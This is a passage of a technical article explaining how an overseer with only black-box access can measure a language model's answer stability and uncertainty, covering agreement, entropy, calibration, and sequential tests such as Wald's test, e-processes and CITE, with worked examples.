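# How many samples an overseer needs before trusting a model's uncertainty

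## What an overseer who sees only outputs can measure

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. Uncertainty estimation uses whatever can be observed to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. This helps people decide whether to act on an answer or check it by hand first.

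The model's developer can read the token probabilities and the network's internal states. Most other people have only black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the replies. Overseers in this position include an outside auditor who buys access like any other customer, a company deciding whether a model should sort its support tickets, and a runtime monitor (a program that sits between a deployed model and its users and holds back doubtful answers). The system behind the interface can be anything from a single model to an agent that searches the web. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats any such system as one random function, which turns a prompt into an output with some probability.

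An overseer who sees only a model's replies learns more mainly by querying it again. Each query costs money, so the overseer wants to stop as soon as there are enough replies. In sequential testing, the overseer fixes a stopping rule in advance and applies it after each reply to decide whether to request another. Before choosing a rule, the overseer needs to know what the replies are evidence for.

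### Token probabilities in late 2026

Some interfaces return token log probabilities, or logprobs, which may spare an overseer from sampling the same question repeatedly. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* defines a logprob as the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token. If a multiple-choice answer is a single letter with a logprob of −0.1, the overseer learns from one query that the model put about 90% on that letter.

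By late 2026 the big providers have mostly closed this route. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support logprobs or custom values of temperature and top_p, which control how random the sampling is. For the wider GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all of these parameters unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that these three still return logprobs with reasoning switched off. Those logprobs would describe the model without reasoning, while the overseer probably cares about how it behaves with reasoning on.

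Anthropic's compatibility layer lets developers use Claude models with code written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for logprobs and returns exactly one reply per call, so collecting ten replies takes ten calls. Models from Claude 4.7 onward also reject any temperature below 1, according to the Chinese edition of that page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.

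Google, by contrast, introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. A year later a developer, J_Kvt, reported on Google's forum that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that this is intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. Since September 2026 Google (2026) has limited the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. Its October release note for Gemini 4 Argon does not mention logprobs. Google has also removed at least some control over sampling, since Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom temperatures (Google, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*).

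Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone who runs one on their own machines can read the probability of every token. But even full logprobs would not show how uncertain a reasoning model is about its answer, because it writes out a long chain of working first and the probability of the final token depends on that working. The model may give 42 with near certainty after one chain and 43 with near certainty after the next, and an overseer can detect this only by running it repeatedly.

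### One question, ten times

Suppose an overseer asks a model the same arithmetic question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. The model answers "42" five times, "42.0" once, "forty-two" once, "43" twice and "36" once.

These ten replies are draws from the answer distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which the model, at fixed settings, gives each distinct answer to this question. The overseer never sees this distribution directly. Any change to the prompt, the reasoning effort or the model version may change it.

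Before counting, the overseer has to decide which replies give the same answer, a step called canonicalization. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses these same three spellings of 42 as an example of replies that should all pass as correct. Grouping them gives counts of seven for 42, two for 43 and one for 36, whereas the leading answer would have had only five without grouping. Grouping can also change which answer leads. If the replies had been "43" four times, "42" three times and "42.0" three times, 43 would have led before grouping and 42 after it. Paragraphs of prose are harder to group than numbers, and mistakes at this step carry over into every later measure.

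The mode is the answer the model would give most often in the long run. Here it is probably 42, though ten draws cannot guarantee that. The margin is the probability of the mode minus the probability of the second most likely answer, and the counts put it at 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it, for $K$ samples with answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and most frequent answer $\hat a$, as

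$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the example it is 0.7. Agreement is a rough instrument at this sample size. With ten samples it moves in steps of 0.1, and with two it can only be 0.5 or 1. It is noisy as well: a model that gives 42 with a true probability of 0.55 will still produce it seven or more times out of ten in about 27% of such trials.

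Agreement depends only on the top answer. Entropy takes in the whole distribution. If the distinct answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

measured in bits. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and reaches $\log_2 k$ when $k$ answers are equally likely. Putting the observed shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into the formula gives 1.16 bits; without canonicalization the same ten replies would have given 1.96.

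These measures can rank the uncertainty of two questions differently. Suppose ten sampled answers split seven and three on one question, and seven, one, one and one on another. Agreement is 0.7 for both. The margin is 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the first looks less settled. Entropy is 0.88 bits for the first and 1.36 bits for the second, so by that measure the second looks less settled. The margin is more useful for judging whether the leading answer might change, and entropy for judging how scattered the model's answers are.

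An overseer can also measure stated confidence by asking the model to write, next to its answer, a number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is, and dividing by 100. This takes only one query. With several samples, Del and colleagues average the stated confidence over only the replies that gave the most frequent answer. If the seven replies of 42 came with confidences of 90, 95, 80, 90, 85, 90 and 100, the average is 0.90, and the confidences given with 43 and 36 are ignored. The same ten replies yield an agreement of 0.7 and a stated confidence of 0.9. The overseer can't tell from the replies which of the two, if either, is close to the chance that 42 is right.

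### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if, among answers given a score of $p$, a share $p$ is correct. It discriminates well if correct answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

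Imagine ten questions, of which the model gets seven right, and two scores for its answers:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 7 correct answers | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Each of the 3 wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | perfect | poor |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Score A is 0.70 on every question, and 70% of the answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But all 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are tied, so the overseer cannot use the score to identify any of the errors. Score B ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so a cut-off at 0.93 would catch all three mistakes. It is still badly calibrated, because answers with a score of 0.90 are never right.

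Score A's defect is more serious than Score B's. An overseer who knows which answers were right can easily fix Score B by reading 0.95 as "right" and 0.90 as "wrong". No relabelling can make Score A separate the errors from the correct answers, because it is 0.70 for every answer. Del and colleagues judge both agreement and stated confidence by AUROC for a related reason. Models often report confidence on a distorted scale, and agreement comes in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples, but AUROC depends only on the ranking. How well each signal ranks answers varies by subject and by model, so it has to be measured.

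### Two things to pay for

Correcting Score B required knowing which answers were right, and an overseer cannot learn that from the replies alone. The overseer therefore needs two separate kinds of data, repeats and labelled questions. A repeat is another sample of the model's answer to the same question, and it gives information about what the model tends to say. A labelled question is one where the overseer knows whether the model's answer is right.

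Each repeated sample costs money. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a 2,000-token reply costs two cents and ten of them cost twenty. Long reasoning costs more. Del and colleagues let their models write up to 60,000 tokens per sample, and a sample of that length would cost sixty cents at the same rate. Agents that take many steps in an outside environment can cost even more, which is why Kher and colleagues look for ways to avoid running every prompt equally often.

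The effort needed to label an answer as correct or incorrect depends on the task. Benchmarks come with an answer key, and the overseer can test code by running it. For other tasks, a person has to read and judge each answer. Mouzouni found that a language model used as a judge, with one call per answer, approved between 38% and 94% of the incorrect answers it saw. An overseer who relied on such a judge would get labels that are often wrong in favour of the model being assessed.

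Mouzouni's procedure uses both repeated samples and labels. For each question, the overseer draws $K$ answers, groups them and ranks the groups by frequency. On a set of $n$ labelled questions, the overseer then counts those where the top-ranked answer is acceptable and divides the count by $n + 1$. The result, which Mouzouni calls the reliability level, estimates how often the model's most frequent answer is right. With 99 labelled questions and 90 acceptable top answers, it is 90/100, or 90%. In Mouzouni's tests, it ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Without labels, the overseer could have ranked the answers in both cases but could not have detected this difference in reliability.

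### Three claims that need separate evidence

An overseer who says that a model can be trusted because it keeps giving the same answer is usually making three claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false: that the answer is stable, that stability predicts correctness, and that it still does so in deployment.

Suppose the correct answer to the arithmetic question is 42, but the model always drops a carry and answers 43. Ten repeats then give an agreement of 1, an estimated margin of 1 and an entropy of 0. None of these measures uses the correct answer. The model would have given the same ten replies if 43 had been correct, so the replies cannot show whether it is. More repeats would not help, but the overseer could settle the question with a single label giving the correct answer.

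Mouzouni points out that more sampling can even make matters worse. As samples accumulate, the majority answer converges on the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. If a model gives the wrong answer to a question with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4, a single sample is right 40% of the time, the majority of three samples 35%, the majority of eleven about 25%, and the majority of 101 about 2%.

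Agreement among a model's answers can still be a sign of correctness, since a model may well be right more often on questions where its answers agree than on questions where they vary. But this is a pattern across many questions, and the overseer needs labelled questions to establish it. If an audit finds that 95% of the model's unanimous answers are correct, the overseer has reason to be about 95% confident in the next unanimous answer. Without the audit, ten identical replies are evidence only of how the model tends to answer.

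An audit describes the questions and the model that the overseer had at the time. Mouzouni's guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled questions and the later ones behave like draws from one shuffled pack. Auditing a model on school mathematics and then using it for tax returns breaks that assumption. The model can also change while the questions stay the same. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was automatically sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An overseer who had audited 3.7 Flash in September and kept sending requests under the old name was by then monitoring a different model. Smaller changes also matter. On 25 September OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three days after their release, and advised customers whose work involved images to run their evaluations again. To find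 out whether an earlier audit still applies, an overseer needs new labels for the current model's answers to questions from actual use.

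## How to test while still sampling

Stability is the only one of the three claims that an overseer can test without labels, using only repeated samples. The overseer must first state it as a precise claim about the answer distribution. A convenient choice is that a particular answer has a probability above one half, which guarantees that it is the mode.

In the arithmetic example, the overseer asks the question once, gets 42, and wants to know whether the model gives 42 more than half the time. The first reply only determines which answer to test, so it isn't counted. Choosing the most frequent answer in a batch and then testing it on the same batch would bias the test in that answer's favor. Rules that handle many possible answers, unknown beforehand, are more complicated. Each later reply is counted as either 42 or not 42. The calculations below assume that the replies are independent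 and that the probability of 42 never changes.

The overseer can make two kinds of error. A false certification, or type I error, is declaring that 42 has a probability above one half when it doesn't. α is the highest probability of this error that the overseer will allow. A missed certification, or type II error, is ending the test without declaring that 42 has a probability above one half when it does. The probability of this error is β. The overseer can limit false certifications whatever the true probability is, but a limit on missed certifications only makes sense for a stated true probability, because the overseer can't reliably distinguish 0.501 from 0.5 with any practical number of replies.

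### The cost of repeated looks

The simplest test fixes the number of replies in advance. Suppose the overseer allows a 5% chance of false certification. The hardest case to guard against is a true probability of exactly one half, where $n$ replies are all 42 with probability $1/2^n$. That is 6.25% for four replies and 3.1% for five, so the overseer samples five replies and certifies 42 if all five give that answer.

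Now suppose one of the five dissents. If the overseer had planned eight replies, one dissent would have been acceptable, because at least seven out of eight agree only 9/256 of the time, or 3.5%. It is tempting to draw three more replies and apply that standard. But this gives 42 two chances to pass, and the probability that it passes on one of them is

$$\frac{1}{32} + \frac{5}{32}\cdot\frac{1}{8} \approx 5.1\%.$$

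The first term is the chance that the first five replies all agree, and the second is the chance of one dissent among the first five replies, followed by three that agree. The total is just over the limit, but it grows with further tests. An overseer who runs an ordinary 5% test after every reply and stops at the first pass falsely certifies 9.9% of the time within 20 replies.

Medical researchers met this problem long ago, because they like to check a trial's results before it ends. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the error rates for a 5% test repeated at equal intervals on normally distributed measurements. Two looks raise the chance of a false positive to 8%, ten to 19% and a hundred to 37%. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain. The rate climbs more slowly for 42, partly because a count of replies moves in coarse steps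 and cannot pass the test before the fifth reply.

Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter level at each look. For ten looks it is 1.06% instead of 5%, so the overseer would need seven agreeing replies instead of five. But the number of looks has to be fixed in advance. That suits a trial committee that meets twice a year, but an overseer may want to keep sampling while the replies remain ambiguous.

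### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that allows a decision after every observation. It compares two specific hypotheses, for instance that 42 has probability 0.5 and that it has probability 0.8. After each reply the overseer updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the replies so far if 0.8 is true, divided by their probability if 0.5 is true. An agreeing reply multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a dissent multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After $a$ agreeing replies and $d$ dissents it is

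$$L = 1.6^{a} \times 0.4^{d}.$$

The overseer certifies 42 once the ratio reaches an upper boundary, gives up once it falls to a lower one, and otherwise asks again. The usual boundaries are

$$\text{upper} = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha},$$

which come to 19 and about 0.053 when both error rates are 5%.

The upper boundary limits false certification because every sequence of replies that ends there is at least 19 times as probable under 0.8 as under 0.5. Summed over all these sequences, the chance of certifying is therefore also at least 19 times as high under 0.8. Since that chance can't exceed 1, the chance of certifying falsely, under 0.5, is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. It is usually lower, because the ratio tends to overshoot 19.

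If every reply agrees, the likelihood ratio is 16.8 after six replies and 26.8 after seven, so Wald's test ends at the seventh. If the first four replies all dissent, the ratio falls to 0.026 and the test ends with the opposite conclusion.

Most runs are less tidy than this, so the overseer also needs the average length. Write $Z$ for the logarithm of the factor that one reply contributes. The average log-ratio at the end of the test equals the average number of replies, $E(N)$, times the average of $Z$. If we pretend that the ratio always stops exactly on a boundary, this gives the approximations in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*:

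$$E_0(N) \approx \frac{\alpha \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}}{E_0(Z)}, \qquad E_1(N) \approx \frac{(1-\beta) \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} + \beta\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}}{E_1(Z)},$$

where the subscript 0 means that 0.5 is true and 1 means that 0.8 is true. In the example the numerators are −2.65 and 2.65. The average of $Z$ is −0.223 under 0.5 and 0.193 under 0.8. The test therefore takes about 12 replies on average if the true probability is 0.5 and about 14 if it is 0.8. The real averages are somewhat higher because of the jumps past the boundaries. A fixed-length test with the same two error rates needs 28 replies, of which at least 19 have to agree.

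Wald's test typically cuts the average sample size by about half. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates the exact reduction for an idealized problem in which evidence arrives as a continuous random path instead of in separate replies. The reduction is 51% when both error rates are 5%, and between 36% and 75% for other equal error rates. It grows slowly as the overseer demands more certainty, reaching 70% only when both error rates are about two in ten million.

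Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, whichever of the two hypotheses is true, no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. An individual run can still be long, and the result covers only the two probabilities that the overseer named. If the true probability of 42 is about 0.66, the evidence favors neither hypothesis on average, and the same kind of approximation gives an average of 20 replies. For some probabilities between the two hypotheses, the average can exceed the length of the fixed test, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

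The verdict can also be misleading in that middle range. If an answer's true probability is 0.6, the test would end at the lower boundary about three times in four, even though the probability is above one half, because 0.6 is closer to 0.5 than to 0.8. The 5% limit on missed certifications applies only to answers with a probability of 0.8 or more.

*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied Wald's test to language models to reduce the tokens used in majority voting. It tested whether the leading answer was more common than the runner-up by comparing two values, 0.5 and 0.5001, for the leader's share of the two answers' combined votes. It set α to 5% but β to almost 95%, which in effect removed the protection against missed certifications. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, OpenAI's o3-mini at medium reasoning effort used 85% fewer tokens with this test than with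 40 samples per problem, and its accuracy stayed at 90%.

These settings save money, but they don't give a 5% error rate. The upper boundary is 1.0005 and each agreeing reply multiplies the ratio by 1.0002, so sampling stops as soon as the leader is three votes ahead. If an overseer tested one answer named in advance with the same settings, the test would stop when that answer was three votes ahead or one behind. An answer with a probability of one half would pass 25% of the time. Wald's boundaries give roughly the intended error rates only when the ratio stops close to them, and here one disagreeing reply can move it well past the lower boundary.

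### Betting against a hypothesis

Wald's test ends when the ratio reaches either boundary. For open-ended monitoring, an overseer can use an e-process, which is a running measure of evidence. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes it as the capital of someone betting against a hypothesis.

Imagine that the overseer starts with \$1 and bets against the hypothesis that 42 has a probability of one half or less. Before each reply, the overseer stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the current capital on 42 at even odds. An agreeing reply multiplies the capital by $1+\lambda$ and a dissent multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. If the true probability of 42 is $p$, the expected multiplier is

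$$p(1+\lambda) + (1-p)(1-\lambda) = 1 + \lambda(2p-1),$$

which is at most 1 whenever $p$ is at most one half. If the hypothesis is true, then, the overseer can't expect to make money, and a large profit is evidence that it is false. With a stake of 60% the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.4, so the capital is exactly Wald's likelihood ratio for 0.8 against 0.5.

More formally, an e-process is a quantity that is never negative, depends only on the data so far, and has an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis whenever the overseer stops. The decision to stop may depend on past replies but not on future ones. Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, then limits how often the capital $K_t$ can ever become large when the hypothesis is true:

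$$P\left(K_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

For α = 5%, the chance that the capital ever reaches \$20 is at most 5%.

To prove this, suppose the overseer quits on reaching \$20 or after $N$ replies, whichever comes first. Quitting early cannot turn a fair or losing game into a profitable one, so the expected final capital is still at most \$1. If the overseer reaches \$20 with probability $P$, those runs alone contribute at least $20P$ to the expected capital. So $20P \le 1$, and $P$ is at most 5%. This holds for any $N$, so the limit also applies to sampling that never ends.

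The overseer may therefore stop at any time. In an ordinary test, each look at the results adds another chance of error, but Ville's inequality puts a single 5% limit on the chance of ever reaching \$20. The overseer can check after each reply, stop when the budget runs out and resume the same count next week, provided that the model still behaves the same way. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid. It works in only one direction. Low capital isn't evidence that 42 is below one half, because someone who stakes nothing keeps exactly \$1 whatever the model replies.

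For a simple hypothesis, the mathematics is the same as in Wald's test. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) describe the difference as more conceptual. Wald's test stops at boundaries set beforehand, which they consider too rigid for monitoring forecasts continuously.

### Why it helps to spread the bets

The size of the stake affects how fast the capital grows. An overseer who stakes everything each time doubles the money with every agreeing reply and has \$32 after five, so she can certify a unanimous answer as quickly as with the fixed-length test. But a single dissent permanently reduces her capital to zero. The 60% stake leaves some capital after a dissent, but it is too large for an answer with a probability of 0.6. The capital then shrinks by about 8% per reply in the long run, even though the answer's probability is above one half.

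The stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run is $2p-1$, which is 60% if $p$ is 0.8 and 20% if $p$ is 0.6. The overseer would have to know $p$ to choose this stake, but $p$ is the quantity under test.

The way out is to divide the initial dollar among many stakes and leave each share to grow or shrink by itself. The total is still an e-process, because an average of quantities whose expected values are at most 1 also has an expected value of at most 1. Spreading the dollar evenly over all stakes from 0 to 1 amounts to spreading it evenly over the probabilities from 0.5 to 1. After $n$ agreeing replies the total is

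$$K_n = \int_0^1 (1+\lambda)^n \, d\lambda = \frac{2^{n+1}-1}{n+1}.$$

The total is \$18.14 after six replies and \$31.88 after seven, so the overseer certifies 42 after seven. If 42 has any probability above one half, some of the money is on stakes that make it grow, and the total will eventually pass \$20. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) divides the money over a finite grid of stakes for the same reason when comparing a chosen answer with its rivals. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) averages over many betting strategies in a monitor that checks for mismatches between an agent's environment and a model of it.

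Now suppose that one early reply dissents and all the others agree. The mixture's capital after $n$ replies becomes

$$K_n = \int_0^1 (1+\lambda)^{n-1}(1-\lambda) \, d\lambda = \frac{2(2^n-1)}{n} - \frac{2^{n+1}-1}{n+1},$$

which is \$18.51 after ten replies and \$30.93 after eleven. In Wald's test the dissent multiplies the ratio by 0.4, which cancels almost two agreeing replies. The ratio is 17.2 after nine replies and 27.5 after ten.

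| Rule | Replies if all agree | Replies with one early dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length test | 5 | 8, if planned in advance |
| Wald's test, 0.5 against 0.8 | 7 | 10 |
| Uniform mixture | 7 | 11 |

Being able to stop at any time therefore requires two or three extra replies here. It requires far more when the true probability is only slightly above one half. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when the true probability is 0.6, a bet tuned to 0.6 reaches 20 within 150 observations only 64% of the time.

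The same authors show where the extra cost comes from. When the hypothesis is true, the expected capital of a bettor who quits at a threshold $b$, or after $N$ observations, accounts for the initial dollar as follows:

$$1 = b\,P(\text{reach } b \text{ by } N) + V + D + R.$$

Here $V$ is the expected amount by which the capital overshoots the threshold, $D$ is the expected loss from bets that were worse than fair, and $R$ is the money left in runs that never reached the threshold. Ville's inequality leaves out these three terms. For a bet tuned to 0.9, a threshold of 20 and at most 50 observations, overshoot accounts for 30 cents of the dollar, and the true rate of false certification is 3.5%, below the 5% bound from Ville's inequality.

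An overseer who commits to a maximum number of replies can recover some of this by lowering the threshold. For the bet tuned to 0.6, de la Peña and colleagues find that a limit of 150 observations allows a threshold of 13.15, which raises the chance of certifying an answer whose true probability is 0.6 from 64% to 71%. With 42 and a limit of ten replies, the uniform mixture can use a threshold of 10.5. The overseer then certifies after five unanimous replies, or after nine replies with one dissent. The chance of false certification is 1/32 + 5/512, or 4.1%. An overseer who continues past the tenth reply can no longer rely on that figure.

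### Bayesian thresholds

A Bayesian stopping rule looks simpler. The overseer starts with a prior, a distribution describing how likely each value of $p$ is before any replies come in, and updates it after each reply to get the posterior. The overseer stops when the posterior probability that $p$ is above one half reaches 95%.

Suppose sampling stops once the posterior probability that the model answers 42 more than half the time reaches 95%. With a prior that treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, this probability is $1 - 1/2^{n+1}$ after $n$ replies that all agree on 42. That is 93.8% after three replies and 96.9% after four, so four are enough. With one early dissent, seven replies in total are enough. But if the true probability is exactly one half, the rule falsely certifies 42 within ten replies in 11% of cases. Lee and colleagues object that Adaptive Consistency, a 2023 method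 that stops sampling at a 95% posterior threshold, ignores this kind of error.

A Bayesian could reply that the 95% is meant to describe the share of certified answers that deserve certification, whereas an error-rate guarantee limits the share of undeserving answers that get certified. The Bayesian figure depends on the prior. If $p$ varies across the overseer's questions as the prior describes, at least 95% of the certified answers have a probability above one half, no matter how often the overseer looked.

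The number of agreeing replies an overseer needs depends on the prior. Suppose that every answer has a probability of either 0.5 or 0.8. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which in this case is Wald's likelihood ratio. If the overseer thinks the two values equally likely, a 95% posterior for 0.8 takes seven agreeing replies, as in Wald's test. An overseer who starts out 90% sure of 0.8 needs two, and one who starts out 10% sure needs eleven. If the overseer assumes that 90% of answers have a probability of 0.8 when only 10% do, the overseer's posterior after two agreeing replies is 96%, but only 22% of the answers that pass at that point have a probability of 0.8.

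The uniform mixture also involves a distribution over probabilities, and its capital is a Bayes factor too. But a bad choice of weights for the mixture only slows certification. Ville's inequality holds for any weights the overseer fixes beforehand, so the 5% limit still holds.

Medical researchers still disagree about how much repeated looks matter for Bayesian methods. According to *Evidence‐Based Approaches to Quality Improvement*, a review of adaptive trials in health services, some studies find acceptable false positive rates while others find that the rate depends on the prior. The review recommends simulating the design before using it. An overseer can do this on a laptop, without querying the model, by generating artificial replies with a probability of one half and counting how many runs pass.

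An error-rate guarantee has its own weakness when most answers are unstable. Suppose an overseer runs Wald's test on 1,000 questions, and the candidate answer has a probability of 0.5 on 900 of them and 0.8 on the other 100. At the nominal error rates, 45 of the 900 pass and 95 of the 100 pass, so about a third of the answers that pass are unstable. A posterior with the right prior would have accounted for the shortage of stable answers.

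A posterior threshold therefore suits an overseer who has already sampled many similar questions and knows roughly how often the model gives stable answers. An error-rate guarantee is safer when the questions are unfamiliar or the result has to convince someone who might reject the prior. Among tests with such a guarantee, the fixed-length test needs the fewest samples when the overseer expects nearly all the answers to agree and can send all the queries at once. Wald's test suits an overseer who can name the lowest probability worth detecting and needs a yes-or-no answer. The mixture suits one who can't name that probability or doesn't know in advance when the sampling will stop.

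## Deciding when one question has been asked often enough

The tests so far certify an answer by showing that its probability is above one half, but many questions have no answer that likely. Suppose a model answers 42 with probability 0.35, 43 with probability 0.2, and hundreds of other numbers the rest of the time. The mode is 42, but a test against one half would almost never certify it. The overseer has to show instead that 42 is more likely than each other answer. On an open question, nobody can list the other answers in advance, and a likely one may not have appeared in the samples yet.

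Ota and colleagues designed CITE for this problem. The overseer names a target answer $r$ before the count begins and tries to reject the hypothesis that some other answer is at least as likely:

$$p_r \le \max_{a \ne r} p_a.$$

The probability of ever rejecting it wrongly is at most α, however many answers are possible and whenever sampling stops.

### How CITE works

CITE combines a test against the runner-up, a lower bound on the target's probability and an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer. With α at 5%, each may fail with a probability of at most α/3, or 1 in 60. The first two are bets of the kind described earlier, so the capital has to reach \$60 instead of \$20.

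In the test against the runner-up, the overseer bets on the target and against the most frequent other answer so far. Replies that give neither leave the capital alone. With a stake of $\lambda$, after $N_r$ votes for the target and $N_a$ for the runner-up, the capital is

$$E = (1+\lambda)^{N_r}(1-\lambda)^{N_a}.$$

The runner-up may change as replies come in, but this does no harm because the capital against a rarer answer is always higher. Once the capital against the runner-up reaches the target, the capital against every other answer seen so far has reached it too.

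To find the lower bound $L$, the overseer takes each possible value $q$ of the target's probability and bets against the hypothesis that the probability is $q$ or less. A reply that gives the target multiplies the capital on that bet by $1+\lambda(1-q)$, and any other reply multiplies it by $1-\lambda q$. Once the capital reaches \$60, the overseer can rule out $q$. $L$ is the highest value ruled out.

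The upper bound covers answers that have not appeared. An answer with probability $u$ has a $(1-u)^t$ chance of not appearing in $t$ replies. At most $1/u$ answers can be at least that likely, so the chance that one or more of them is missing is at most $(1-u)^t/u$. The upper bound $U$ is the smallest $u$ for which $(1-u)^t/u$ is no more than 1/60. Ota and colleagues prove that the bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the overseer can check it after every reply.

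The overseer certifies the target once $E$ is at least 60 and $L$ is above $U$. If no other answer has appeared, there is no runner-up to test, so the overseer only needs $L$ to be above $U$.

Suppose the target is not the mode, so some rival is at least as likely. If the rival has already appeared, certification requires the bet against it to reach \$60, which has a probability of at most 1/60. If it has not appeared, $L$ can exceed $U$ only if $L$ is above the target's true probability or $U$ is below the rival's. Each of these also has a probability of at most 1/60, so the probability of false certification is at most 3/60, or 5%.

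Here is how the rule works out for 42 with the runner-up bet fixed at 0.5 and the bet on the target's probability fixed at 1.5:

| Votes for 42 | Votes for other answers | $E$ | $L$ | $U$ | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | no runner-up | 0.47 | 0.50 | no |
| 8 | none | no runner-up | 0.55 | 0.46 | yes |
| 11 | 1 | 43 | 0.54 | 0.35 | no |
| 12 | 1 | 65 | 0.57 | 0.33 | yes |
| 12 | 14, all different | 65 | 0.21 | 0.20 | yes |

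Eight unanimous replies are enough to certify 42. If one of the first eight dissents, 42 needs twelve votes. A second dissent raises this to fourteen if it gives the same rival answer, but not if it gives a new one. In the last row, 42 has only 12 of 26 votes, but the rule still certifies it because no single rival has nearly as many.

The fixed bets keep the arithmetic simple. The version Ota and colleagues tested spreads the money over several stakes and needs nine unanimous replies instead of eight.

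### Taking the target from the first reply

The guarantee requires a target that doesn't depend on the counted replies. As before, an overseer with no candidate in mind can take it from an uncounted first reply. The later replies are independent of the first, so for each possible target the 5% limit holds as if the overseer had chosen it beforehand. A false certification also requires the first reply to differ from the mode, which gives

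$$P(\text{false certification}) = \sum_{r \text{ not the mode}} p_r \, P(\text{certify } r) \le \alpha\,(1 - p_{\text{mode}}).$$

If the mode has a probability of 0.8, the limit is 1%. With the fixed bets, an overseer who starts with no candidate therefore needs nine replies in all if every reply gives the same answer.

In the other 20% of cases, however, the overseer tests the wrong answer, and the test will probably never end. The overseer can make this rarer by taking the most frequent answer among five replies as the target and then discarding those replies. If there are only two answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, this target is right 94% of the time. The overseer can also replace a target that has fallen behind and start again with fresh replies, provided that the error levels of all the attempts add up to no more than 5%.

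Counting every reply and certifying whichever answer is ahead would be more convenient. Ota and colleagues say this requires a correction because the leading answer can change, and they leave open whether the number of replies needed would still be independent of the number of possible answers.

### How the margin determines the cost

Write $p$ for the target's probability and $\delta$ for its margin over the runner-up. Ota and colleagues prove that, with suitable stakes, the average number of replies CITE needs is at most a constant times

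$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha) + \log(1/\delta)}{\delta^2} + \frac{\log(1/\alpha) + \log(1/p)}{p}.$$

They also prove a lower bound for every rule with the same guarantee. For targets with a probability $p$ of up to one half and a margin of at least $\delta$, the hardest case takes on average at least a constant times

$$\log(1/\alpha)\left(\frac{p}{\delta^2} + \frac{1}{p}\right).$$

The $\delta^2$ term accounts for the samples needed to separate the target from the runner-up, and the $1/p$ term for those needed to rule out an unseen rival. CITE's bound nearly matches the lower bound, but it has $1/\delta^2$ where the lower bound has $p/\delta^2$. This difference matters when even the mode is rare. Tightening α from 5% to 1% raises the lower bound by about half. Halving a small margin roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to separate the top two answers.

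A sharper version of the lower bound has no unknown constant. If the two most likely answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the average number of replies is at least

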